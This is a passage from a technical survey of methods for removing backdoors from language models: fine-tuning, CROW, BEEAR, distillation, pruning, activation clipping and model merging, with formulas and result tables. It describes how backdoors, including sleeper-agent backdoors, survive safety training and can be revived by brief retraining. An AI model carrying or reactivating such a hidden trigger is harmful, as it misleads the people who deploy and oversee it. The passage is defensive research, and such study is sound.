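Customers may fine-tune a purified model again, and Kim and colleagues leave the effect on NEEDLE's repairs to future work. The tests that follow all include some poisoned examples in the new training data, so they show how easily a purified model relearns its backdoor. They don't test whether harmless training can revive it.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers. Several defences had achieved a low attack success rate, but brief training on a small set with a few poisoned examples restored most of it. The same training did not implant the backdoor in clean models or restore it in models purified using the real trigger with correct labels. Lasting removal is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

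Their explanation is that most defences leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model, so a little training is enough to move them back. They also reactivated backdoors in purified models without retraining, by adding small, specially computed changes to the input images.

Tong and colleagues tested GMS and PURE on a language model with a re-tuning attack that used 0.1% of the original poisoned training set. Re-tuning also raised the attack success rate (ASR) for WAG, a defence that averages the weights of several models, from 84.4% to 98.2%. After subtracting the rise for the clean model, the increase in ASR was 2.7 points for GMS and 7.6 for PURE. The comparison gives PURE an advantage, because Tong and colleagues let it use the full clean dataset after finding it hard to get a working model otherwise.

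Even an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that, after its own defence for LoRA backdoors, a single pass over five poisoned examples raised the purified model's ASR from 0% to 100%. A base model that had never had the backdoor was still at 0% at that point. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, the backdoor came back quickly after pruning and more slowly after a method that removes whole directions from the weights.

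Relearning speed matters little when an attacker does the retraining, because an attacker who can train a model on poisoned examples could plant a new backdoor anyway. It is more useful for checking whether the original backdoor is gone. If a purified model relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model learns it, some of the backdoor is probably still in the weights, where an unusual input might activate it.

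### Testing without the trigger

A defender who lacks the trigger has no triggered inputs, so they cannot measure the ASR or the defence score, or run the re-tuning test. They can still measure clean accuracy, capability, harmful responses and KL divergence, but these only show the side effects of purification, not whether it removed the backdoor.

One substitute is to search for the trigger. Hughes and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to study such searches, argue that the defender must at least know what the attacker wanted to achieve. A search for any unusual response would find countless harmless behaviors that work much like backdoors, such as their example of a model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:".

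Searching for a trigger is unreliable even when the attacker's goal is known. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely candidates to find triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. For most models, the planted trigger was among the most effective strings, but so were many others. They also tried GCG, which builds a string step by step using the model's gradients. It found general jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training, but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which also uses the curvature of the model's responses, found the trigger 42% of the time. A defender who finds a harmful string, purifies the model and sees the string stop working may therefore have fixed a jailbreak and left the backdoor in place.

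The search is more informative with a clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models were considerably easier to jailbreak than normal models. If a purified model responds to random strings no more often than a clean model fine-tuned on similar data, it has at least lost that symptom. However, Hughes and colleagues describe their backdoors as crude, and a more careful attacker's backdoor might never have caused the symptom.

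The defender can also plant their own backdoor in a copy of the submitted model, purify the copy and measure the ASR with the trigger they chose. This shows whether the method works on that model, but only for the kinds of backdoor the defender planted.

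## How well do fine-tuning and distillation remove backdoors?

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data. Almost any defender could do this, since it requires only the model's weights and some ordinary examples, but it often fails. The other methods in this section are meant to make it work better, either by adding a term to the training loss (the number that training is designed to reduce) or by using a second model as a teacher.

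### Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor intact

Fine-tuning on clean text normally minimises the language-modelling loss

L_LM = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each correct next token. A backdoored model already does this on clean prompts, because the attacker wanted it to look normal. The loss therefore starts low, and there is little for training to correct.

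The corrections that do happen tend to miss the backdoor. Take one layer that multiplies an incoming activation z by a weight matrix W. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is e zᵀ, where e is the error signal that reaches the layer from the output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −η Σ e zᵀ.

Suppose the trigger adds a component to z in some direction u, and no clean example has any component in that direction, so that zᵀu = 0 for all of them. Then

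ΔW u = −η Σ e (zᵀu) = 0,

and the layer responds to the trigger's component exactly as it did before. Real models are messier. Clean activations overlap a little with u, and changes in other layers can disturb the backdoor by accident. But the argument suggests when clean training should work: when the clean examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor acts, or when the training is heavy enough to disturb everything.

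In the best-known failure, safety training did not remove the backdoor from Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents (2024). *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that had not worked against such backdoors: further safety fine-tuning; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers; and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model against them.

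### Plain fine-tuning in newer tests

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models for five passes over 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from about 99% to an average of 69% on Gemma-3-4B and 65% on Qwen3-4B. The individual results fall into two groups, and almost none are close to these averages.

| What the backdoor makes the model do | ASR after fine-tuning, Gemma | ASR after fine-tuning, Qwen |
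|---|---|---|
| Answer "You are stupid!" | 0% and 22.5% | 0% and 3.5% |
| Refuse harmless requests | 100% and 100% | 92% and 99.5% |
| Insert a secret key into code | 95% and 98% | 98.5% and 99% |

Each cell gives the results for two triggers, a rare word and a phrase stating the year. Fine-tuning removed most of the insulting behaviour but had little effect on the other behaviours.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in *CROW*, also using 100 Alpaca examples, on three older models: two sizes of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The average ASR of insult backdoors fell to between 10% and 43%, depending on the model, while that of refusal backdoors stayed between 63% and 78%. The ASR of a rare-word refusal backdoor on the smaller Llama-2 rose from 94.5% to 98.5%.

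It isn't clear why insults are easier to remove than refusals. The gradient argument is a plausible explanation for why the code backdoor persists. Kim and colleagues' backdoor acts only when the prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code, and general instructions rarely do both. Even when they inserted the real trigger into the same 100 examples, the ASR for code stayed between 84% and 92%, though it dropped to 0.5% for refusals.

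*Plato's Form* reports very different results for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested four attacks on five classification datasets. On average, fine-tuning lowered the ASR on Llama3-8B to 24%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 50%. The worst result was for the composite backdoor attack on QQP, a dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. After fine-tuning, the model answered only 2% of the clean examples correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers, and its ASR of 14% is little evidence that the backdoor was removed.

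Much of the contrast probably comes from how heavily the two teams trained the models. Kim and colleagues used 100 examples in batches of eight, for about 60 updates. This light training slightly improved average benchmark scores but left most of the backdoors in place. Chen and colleagues do not give the number of examples or steps, but their training was evidently heavy enough to badly damage some models. The tasks also differ. A damaged classifier also stops giving the attacker's label, whereas a chat model that still writes fluent text can keep refusing or inserting keys.

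Light fine-tuning can also change how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. On a Gemma model with the code backdoor, training on those 100 harmless examples raised the rate from 23% to 38%. On both Gemma models with the insult backdoor, the same training lowered it. A defender who checks only the backdoor and the benchmark scores would miss these changes.

### CROW: penalising jumps between layers

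CROW adds a term to the loss that needs no knowledge of the trigger. Min and colleagues observed that, in a clean Llama-2 model, the activation for each token changes smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, a prompt with the trigger caused abrupt changes, mainly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to avoid such jumps. Each training step has four parts:

1. The defender runs clean prompts through the model and records h(l, t), the activation of token t after layer l.
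2. For each layer, the consistency loss measures how far the activation has turned since the layer before:

   L(l) = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l−1, t))],

   where T is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging L(l) over the layers gives L_cons.
3. The defender shifts the token vectors that enter the first layer, h(0), in a direction that makes L_cons larger:

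   h_adv(0) = h(0) + ε × sign(G),

   where G is the gradient of L_cons with respect to h(0) and ε is 0.1. This shift stands in for the unknown trigger.
4. The defender runs the shifted input through the model, computes the consistency loss again as L_adv, and updates the weights to reduce

   L_total = L_LM + α × L_adv.

The coefficient α sets the weight given to smoothness relative to ordinary language modelling. The shift in the third part matters most for refusals. Without it, the ASR of a rare-word refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B fell only to 49%, compared with 20% for the full method.

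Min and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on how much a small difference between two inputs can grow. If layer k can stretch the difference by a factor of at most ζₖ, the difference after l layers is at most ζ₁ × ζ₂ × … × ζₗ times the original. With a factor of 1.2 in each of 32 layers, it could grow 342-fold. CROW is supposed to push the factors towards 1, at which the difference wouldn't grow.

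The argument makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works. A trigger is usually an extra word or phrase rather than a small shift in the existing words, and smoothness around 100 clean prompts does not ensure smoothness elsewhere. The penalty may also inherently hurt performance, since layers do useful work by changing activations. When Min and colleagues raised α from 5.5 to 11 on CodeLlama-7B, a model for programming, the ASR fell from 0.87% to about 0%. The score on MT-Bench, a set of test questions whose answers another language model grades from 0 to 10, also fell, from 3.95 to 3.23.

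CROW does very well in its own paper. With 100 Alpaca examples, Min and colleagues reduced the average ASR to between 0.5% and 7% for each combination of three general models and two target behaviours, and to below 3% for code injection on two CodeLlama models. Their claim that CROW "consistently reduces ASR below 5%" is slightly overstated, since a refusal backdoor with three simultaneous triggers still worked 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B.

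CROW's helpfulness results also look weaker next to those of plain fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B models with insult backdoors, the average MT-Bench score rose from 2.5 to 3.8 after CROW. But the backdoored models scored poorly to begin with, and plain fine-tuning on the same examples raised the score to 5.3, about 1.5 points higher than CROW did.

### Why CROW's results vary so much

Other teams have since used CROW as a baseline and found it much less successful. The table averages the published results for each model. The last column shows MT-Bench scores for Min and colleagues, the relative loss on general benchmarks for Kim and colleagues, and clean accuracy for Chen and colleagues.

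| Tested by | Model | Attack settings | Mean ASR after CROW | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 10 | 2.6% | 3.5 → 4.0 |
| Min and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 10 | 4.5% | 3.8 → 4.6 |
| Min and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 10 | 1.8% | 4.3 → 4.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 5% | 14.8% lost |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 6 | 63% | 4.5% lost |
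| Chen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 20 | 35% | 82% → 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 20 | 45% | 83% → 66% |

The loss on Gemma varied by skill. On one model with a code backdoor, the instruction-following score fell from 74% to 32% and the school mathematics score from 75% to 51%, while the general knowledge score hardly changed.

One cause of the variation is α. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for insults and code injection but 11 for refusals. Kim and colleagues used 5.5 for both insults and refusals, and on Qwen the ASR for refusals stayed above 92%. A higher value might have lowered it. But α probably isn't the only cause, because 5.5 was enough for code injection in the original paper, whereas CROW left the code backdoors on Qwen with ASRs of 87% and 95.5%. The backdoors also differed, since the original one printed a harmless word in response to a trigger, while the later ones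 needed both a trigger and a request for code.

The same settings can also change some models much more than others. In Kim and colleagues' tests on the refusal backdoors, CROW produced a KL divergence of about 0.3 nats per token on Gemma and less than 0.05 on Qwen. CROW barely changed the Qwen models, which fits with their backdoors surviving. It changed the Gemma models a lot, removing most of the backdoor but also some of their abilities.

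Chen and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in a single experiment. Against the composite attack on an emotion dataset, CROW reduced the ASR on Llama3-8B to 4.5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 94% to 51%. On Mistral-7B, accuracy stayed at 90%, but the ASR was still 97%.

How well removal works also depends on the type of attack. Min and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by poisoned data, whereas BadEdit plants them by changing the weights directly. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, BadEdit backdoors still had an average ASR of 63% after CROW, compared with 26% for the other three attacks.

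Some of this is to be expected when rival teams run a method at or near its default settings after tuning their own more carefully. But a real defender could not tune CROW as Min and colleagues did. They chose α by experiment, and they report that raising it by 1 cut one refusal backdoor's success rate from 20% to below 3%. They could measure this because they had the trigger. A defender without it would see only the helpfulness score falling and could not tell whether to stop at 5.5 or go on to 11. The results at fixed settings are therefore a better guide to what CROW will do for such a defender, and they range from near-complete removal to almost none.

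### BEEAR: training against a simulated trigger

BEEAR instead builds on Zeng and colleagues' finding that, in several backdoored models, the trigger shifted activations in roughly the same direction from prompt to prompt. If this holds generally, a defender can look for the shift instead of the trigger. This is much easier than searching through possible strings of words because activations are continuous, so the defender can follow a gradient.

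The defender has to supply three sets of examples. One pairs harmful requests with safe answers, another pairs the same requests with unwanted answers, and the third contains ordinary prompts with good answers. BEEAR then alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the weights fixed and looks for a single shift δ, the same for all the harmful requests, that minimises the average of

loss(unwanted answer, given δ) − loss(safe answer, given δ).

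This δ pushes the model towards the unwanted answers and away from the safe ones. In the second step, BEEAR keeps δ fixed and updates the weights to minimise

average loss(safe answer, given δ) + average loss(good answer to an ordinary prompt, without δ).

The model thus learns to answer safely despite the shift. Zeng and colleagues added this shift, δ, to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best. Without the ordinary prompts, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 were enough to prevent this.

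Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models, seven based on Llama-2-7B and one on Mistral-7B. For the Llama models, they used 400 harmful requests, with just the word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. On five models backdoored by fine-tuning, the ASR fell from 83–91% to 0–9%. On two models whose human-feedback training had been poisoned, it fell from 99% to 0.8% and from 95% to 2.5%. They also compared BEEAR with a search for trigger words. The search did about as well when it assumed the right trigger length and position, but when it searched at the end of the prompt and the real trigger was at the start, the ASR stayed at 79% or more, compared with 8% after BEEAR.

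The eighth model was a copy of the sleeper-agent attack, whose backdoor had become famous for surviving safety training. With the trigger present, the model wrote unsafe code in eight of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and in none after. This is a striking result, but 17 tasks without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 16% at 95% confidence. The unwanted examples were also 1,000 samples from the attacker's own dataset of unsafe code, held back from the training of the backdoor, and a defender who has those already knows a great deal about the attack.

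MT-Bench scores rose slightly on all eight models after BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may have damaged the models. One model scored 3.6 before BEEAR and 4.2 after, while the Llama-2 model the attacker started from scores 6.4.

BEEAR's main limit is that the defender must have a rough idea of what the attacker wants. In Zeng and colleagues' example, training against harmful answers in general might not affect a backdoor that inserts particular web addresses. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, BEEAR was among the more reliable of the older methods. On Llama3-8B, it reduced the attack success rate of virtual prompt injection on the emotion dataset to 13%, with 88% clean accuracy, and that of the composite attack on a sentiment dataset to 22%.

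### Learning from a clean teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In purification, the suspect model is the student. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) introduced the best-known version, NAD, in which the student imitates the teacher's intermediate layers, not its final output. In outline, the student minimises

loss = task loss on clean data + β × distance between the teacher's and the student's attention,

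where "attention" means how strongly a layer responds to the different parts of an input, and β sets the weight of the imitation. If a backdoored image classifier looks at a small patch in the corner, the teacher should train it out of the habit.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD) found its method far more effective than ordinary fine-tuning or pruning. A year later, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, reported that NAD left a noticeable attack success rate (ASR) and lowered accuracy. Their variant also makes the student copy how the teacher's attention maps relate to one another. Against six attacks, they report an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's.

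NAD has not transferred well to language models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, it left an average ASR of 57% over the 20 combinations of dataset and attack, with results ranging from 8% to 86%. Average clean accuracy fell only from 83% to 78%. The gradient argument applies here too, because the student is trained to match the teacher on clean inputs, where the two models already mostly agree, and is not trained on how to behave when the trigger is present.

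W2SDefense changes the teacher. Its name refers to weak-to-strong distillation, in which a small model teaches a large one. The defender trains a small clean model on the task, which is cheap, then uses it to teach the large suspect model with LoRA. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, combine two kinds of imitation:

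loss = task loss + a × difference in outputs + b × difference in internal features,

with a and b as weights. They found that matching the outputs gave more stable protection than matching the features.

On the film reviews of SST-2, W2SDefense reduced the ASR of BadNet to 2.2%, 6.3% and 7.0% on three models, with clean accuracy around 96%. A model without any backdoor can score about 4% on this kind of test, so little of the backdoor can have remained. The ASR of ProAttack, which uses the wording of the prompt as its trigger, varied more, at 10.7%, 5.0% and 33.7%. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included W2SDefense in their comparisons, so it hasn't had the kind of outside test in which CROW did badly. It also needs clean data from the model's own task. Such data is easy to get for a film-review classifier, but a service that doesn't know what a model is for could not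 train the teacher.

DUP, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, first tries to identify poisoned examples, then makes the model unlearn them by training it to stop giving its old answers. This avoids the gradient problem because the training includes inputs with the trigger. But it works only if the defender has such inputs, for instance in a training set of doubtful origin, so it can't help a firm that downloaded only the weights.

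### How this family meets the four requirements

These methods are not very reusable, because each round of training repairs only one model and the next model needs its own. But the data can be reused. Two of the papers use the same 100 Alpaca examples for every model, and BEEAR's harmful requests would work for any chat model. A W2SDefense teacher could in principle teach several suspect models if they all do the same task.

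BEEAR is the easiest to customize because a defender who suspects a particular kind of misbehaviour can write examples of it and train against them. CROW's only comparable setting is α, and choosing it well requires some idea of whether the backdoor causes refusals or something else. The distillation methods also let a defender use knowledge of the task, but they don't work without it.

These methods all offer poor interpretability. Plain fine-tuning and distillation produce new weights without showing what was wrong with the old ones. CROW's plots of jumps between layers are informative, but Min and colleagues needed prompts with the trigger to draw them. BEEAR finds a shift δ at a known layer that brings out the unwanted behaviour, but the defender can't read a trigger from it or be sure that it has anything to do with the backdoor. A shift that makes a model answer "Sure" to harmful requests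 may just be a general way around its safety training, and the defender could probably find one in a clean model too.

*Plato's Form* gives all the methods the lower grade for runtime efficiency because they train every submitted model separately. The grade is harsh for CROW, which took Min and colleagues less than four minutes per model.

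## How well do probing, pruning and model merging remove backdoors?

Fine-tuning on clean data changes weights throughout the model and disrupts the backdoor only incidentally. Probing and pruning are more selective methods, meant to find and disable the parts that carry the backdoor. Merging mixes the suspect model's weights with those of other models, or replaces some of them.

### Probing for abnormal activity

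Probing means running clean inputs through a model and recording the activations. The backdoor is inactive on those inputs, so the defender records only normal activity. They can then watch for activity outside the normal range while the model is in use, or remove parts that do little on clean inputs, which may respond to the trigger.

BadActs, which Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, watches the model in use:

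1. For each neuron (one number in a layer's activation vector), the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a small clean dataset.
2. For each new input, BadActs counts the share of neurons that stay between μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ. A low share marks the input as suspicious. The threshold is deliberately strict, so that it also catches about 20% of clean inputs.
3. On suspicious inputs, BadActs forces each activation a back into a permitted range:

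   a′ = max(z_low, min(a, z_up)).

A separate optimisation sets the limits z_low and z_up, making each range as narrow as possible while keeping the model's outputs on clean examples nearly the same. If a neuron's limits are −0.1 and 0.5 and the trigger drives it to 1.4, the next layer receives 0.5.

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on BERT-base, a small classifier with 110 million parameters, using four attacks on each of four datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 23.9%, compared with 71.2% for the better of two defences that delete suspicious words from the input. Clean accuracy averaged 93.1%, about one point below that of unattacked models. The ASR ranged from 6% to 19% for rare-word triggers and from 11% to 58% for a biblical-style trigger. Some of these remaining successes aren't due to the backdoor. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, the ASR for the biblical style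 was 47%, but a clean model would have reached 34% on the same rewritten tweets.

*Plato's Form* lists BadActs among purification methods, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it is really a filter that works inside the model.

### Pruning neurons and weights

Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to repair the damage. Defenders who don't know the trigger usually decide when to stop deleting neurons by measuring accuracy on clean inputs. For example, *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) stopped pruning when this accuracy fell by more than 4%.

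Wanda ranks individual weights and involves no training. Its inventors meant it for making language models smaller, but Chen and colleagues use it as a simple baseline for purification. Each weight w gets the score

score = |w| × |a|,

where a is the activation that the weight multiplies, estimated on clean prompts. The defender sets the weights with the lowest scores to zero. A weight of 0.5 whose input averages 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 whose input averages 1 scores 0.05. Wanda would delete the first, although it is ten times as large. In principle this suits backdoors, because a weight that only matters when the trigger is present should have a small a on clean prompts.

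Wanda and fine-pruning both leave much of the backdoor in place. *Lethe* (Chen et al.) tested them on Llama-2 with two classification datasets and five attacks. The attack success rate averaged 95% before any defence, 64% after Wanda and 33% after fine-pruning. Neither method lowered average clean accuracy.

The results for code were worse. A backdoored Llama model solved 7.3% of the HumanEval programming problems and inserted the attacker's line of code in 43% of triggered cases. After Wanda or fine-pruning, it solved none of the problems but still inserted the line in 32% and 35% of triggered cases, respectively. A neuron may be inactive on the clean examples only because they don't include the tasks it is needed for, and a backdoor may depend on neurons that ordinary prompts use regularly.

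### Pruning attention heads

PURE prunes attention heads, the parts of a layer that set how much each token draws on the others. Tong and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline, describe three steps. PURE first fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data. It then removes heads whose attention differs between clean and poisoned text, stopping when accuracy reaches a set threshold, and finally fine-tunes again to even out the attention of the remaining heads. The table gives the range over four attacks in their tests.

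| Model and dataset | ASR after PURE | ASR of a clean model | Accuracy after PURE | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 | 0% | 2–17% | 51% | 96% |
| RoBERTa-large, OLID | 76–100% | 29–54% | 72–79% | 85% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 33% | 12–37% | 34% | 88% |
| RoBERTa-large, AG News | 3–9% | 0.5–2% | 85–86% | 95% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 11–66% | 4–22% | 91–92% | 93% |

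On MNLI, which has three classes, the purified RoBERTa model did no better than guessing, as on SST-2. On OLID, PURE damaged the model and left the backdoor working. BERT-base fared much better. It kept its accuracy, and Tong and colleagues say that PURE "performs well" on it, but the learnable word substitution attack (LWS) still succeeded 66% of the time, three times the rate for a clean model.

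Tong and colleagues suspect that PURE's stopping rule breaks the model, because a well-trained model starts far above the accuracy threshold and PURE removes a great many heads before it stops. The architecture may not be the only cause, because the clean data also differed. On SST-2, PURE had clean examples from SST-2 itself for BERT-base, but film reviews from another dataset, IMDB, for RoBERTa-large.

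Defenders can also choose which attention heads to prune by rules other than PURE's. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing heads without knowing the trigger or having a clean model. Choosing by gradients worked best against sentence-structure triggers, while reinforcement learning and an uncertainty-based method worked better against style triggers, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which method to choose.

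### Obliviate counters a backdoor in the base model

*Plato's Form* describes Obliviate as another pruning method, which probes LoRA modules or other adapters (small trainable layers added to a frozen model) and resets the suspicious parts. The original paper, *Obliviate* by Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), contains neither step. It assumes that the backdoor is in the frozen base model and that the defender is about to train new, clean adapters on top. Obliviate changes that training so that the adapters counteract the backdoor:

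loss = task loss − λ₁ × size of the adapter weights + λ₂ × size of the attention scores.

The second term makes the adapters larger, which gives them more influence relative to the frozen weights. The third discourages the model from concentrating its attention on a single token, as backdoored models tend to do with a trigger word. The size of the attention scores (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 1 if all the attention goes to one token, but 0.5 if it is spread evenly over four tokens, with a score of 0.25 each.

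The defender can set λ₁ and λ₂ without knowing the trigger, by choosing the largest values that lower validation accuracy by no more than 2%. Against backdoors planted for a specific task, Obliviate left an attack success rate of 2% to 3% when the triggers were words, 15% to 22% when the trigger was a writing style and 31% to 43% when it was a sentence structure. This makes sense because a style or structure has no single token to withdraw attention from. Kim, Song and colleagues tested only BERT and RoBERTa, and their method cannot help someone who receives a finished model with the adapters already trained.

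### Averaging with other models

Merging does not require locating the backdoor. Fine-mixing, an early version, mixes the suspect weights with the original pre-trained ones and then fine-tunes the result. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) reports an average attack success rate (ASR) on BERT of 46% after Fine-mixing and 29% after Fine-purifying, a refined version.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, dropped the fine-tuning and simply averaged the suspect model with others that do the same task:

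W_merged = (W_suspect + W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁) ÷ n.

Suppose a suspect model is merged with five others by averaging their weights, and its backdoor is a weight change u that the others don't share. The merged model keeps only u/6, while a change that all six share, such as what they learned about the task, stays at full size. A model's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so u/6 may still be enough for the backdoor to work, but usually it isn't.

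Merging can work even if the other models have backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different. With BERT-base on SST-2, Arora and colleagues merged five models backdoored by five different attacks with one clean model. The merged model had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 23.1%, against 18.4% for a clean model alone, and its accuracy was 92.9%. Merging the five backdoored models without the clean one worked nearly as well. Merging one backdoored model with one clean model worked much worse, with ASRs between 35% and 66%.

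Merging works even less well when the partner models were trained on other data. When the only partner was a clean model trained on IMDB, the BadNet backdoor kept an ASR of 99.5%. Adding models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews lowered it to 13.1%. Merging can also fail when the backdoored model was trained for longer than the clean one. Averaging a backdoored model trained for nine passes over the data with a clean one trained for three left an ASR of 67.3%. An attacker could exploit this by training longer than usual.

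All the models must have the same architecture and do the same kind of task. Such models are easy to find for a standard benchmark. Tong and colleagues found 262 BERT-base models and 74 Llama-7B models on Hugging Face that were trained on SST-2. There may be none for a firm's own classification scheme.

### Lethe: training the clean partner

*Lethe* solves the supply problem by making the partner. The defender trains a clean model from the same base with LoRA, on a small part of their own data. Chen and colleagues speak of less than 10%, but their default was 10%, or 1,600 examples for the Emotion dataset. They then merge the two models by spherical interpolation:

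W_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) × W_suspect + sin(tφ) × W_clean] ÷ sin φ,

where φ is the angle between the two sets of weights and t sets the clean model's share. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually point in almost the same direction. When φ is small, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted average

W_merged ≈ (1 − t) × W_suspect + t × W_clean.

Chen and colleagues found the same average defence score, 91.4, for both ways of merging.

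Besides merging, Lethe adds neutral evidence to every prompt. It picks keywords with TextRank, an algorithm that ranks words by their links to neighbouring words, and adds their definitions from the dictionary database WordNet. These are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Some are wrong, as when "get" was defined as a return in a ball game. Of 20 failures that Chen and colleagues examined, 12 came from uninformative keywords or the wrong definition.

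Using both merging and the definitions, Lethe reduced the ASR to below 7% for every classification attack on GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1. The ASR was higher, at 8% to 16%, for an attack that spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. These figures overstate how much of the backdoor was removed from the weights, because the definitions lower the ASR without changing the weights. For the composite backdoor attack (CBA) on Emotion with Llama-2, merging alone left an ASR of 12.9%, and adding the definitions lowered it to 3.1%. On GPT2-XL and DeepSeek-R1, merging accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

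Lethe's advantage over plain fine-tuning is also narrower than the averages suggest. On Llama-2, CBA's ASR was still 100% after fine-tuning, but between 3% and 7% after Lethe. For the other four attacks, ASR averaged 4% after fine-tuning and 3% after Lethe, but clean accuracy was 92% after fine-tuning and 83% after Lethe. Several of these attacks had badly damaged the model, and fine-tuning repaired more of the damage.

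Two further tests examine Lethe's assumptions. In the first, GPT-5 wrote the 1,600 clean examples, and the ASR for CBA rose from 3.1% to 6.7% while accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.2%. A defender without clean data can therefore still use Lethe, but with a higher ASR and lower accuracy. In the second, the attacker subtracted a clean model's weights in advance to cancel out the merge. The paper reports the ASR after Lethe for this attack as 15.3% in its table but 8.59% in its text.

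*Plato's Form* compares ProtoPurify with six baselines, including Lethe, on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPurify consistently balanced removal and accuracy better than any of the six, and they count Lethe's need for clean data from the customer's task as a drawback. Teams usually have a reason to show that a new method beats their old one, so this comparison is no more neutral than the one in *Lethe*, and no unrelated team has tested Lethe yet. Results can also differ greatly between the two papers. Plain fine-tuning badly damaged Llama3-8B in *Plato's Form* but raised average accuracy on Llama-2 from 79% to 92% in *Lethe*.

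### GMS: replacing selected modules

Averaging models keeps part of what each one contributes, including the backdoor. Tong and colleagues argue that this happens because people developed merging to preserve what each model can do, which includes the suspect model's backdoor behavior. GMS instead completely replaces some of the suspect model's weight matrices with those of a single proxy model and leaves the rest unchanged.

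GMS looks for the combination with the highest score:

score = (1 − α) × fall in ASR − α × fall in accuracy,

where both falls are relative to the suspect model and α is 0.4 by default. A higher α protects accuracy, and a lower one favours removal. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so GMS estimates both quantities from the possibly poisoned training data. It takes a random sample as the "clean" set. As the suspected poison, it takes the examples on which the suspect model is most confident, since backdoored models tend to be unusually sure of poisoned examples.

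RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with six kinds of weight matrix in each, so nobody could test every combination of its 144 matrices. GMS uses a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time:

1. Start with all the matrices replaced by the proxy's.
2. Try giving back the suspect model's own matrices for one layer, or for one kind of matrix in all the layers still replaced. At the start there are 24 + 6 = 30 such options.
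3. Carry out the option with the highest score, then repeat.
4. Stop when the score has not improved for a set number of rounds or nothing is left to give back, and return the best version found.

Take a suspect model with an ASR of 98% and an accuracy of 95%. With everything replaced, suppose that the ASR is 10% and the accuracy 89%. The score is

0.6 × 88 − 0.4 × 6 = 50.4.

Giving back layer 3 raises accuracy to 92% and leaves the ASR at 10%:

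0.6 × 88 − 0.4 × 3 = 51.6.

Giving back one kind of attention matrix in every layer raises accuracy to 94%, but the ASR climbs to 40%:

0.6 × 58 − 0.4 × 1 = 34.4.

GMS would give back layer 3 and keep the proxy's attention matrices, which the backdoor seems to need.

Tong and colleagues report that GMS was highly effective even against LWS, which had defeated most of the other defences they tested. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, GMS reduced the ASR of LWS from 98.0% to 9.7%, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.7%. The table shows each model's result next to a clean one.

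| Model | LWS before GMS | LWS after GMS | LWS on a clean model | Accuracy after GMS | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.0% | 9.7% | 12.8% | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| BERT-base | 98.1% | 27.4% | 22.2% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
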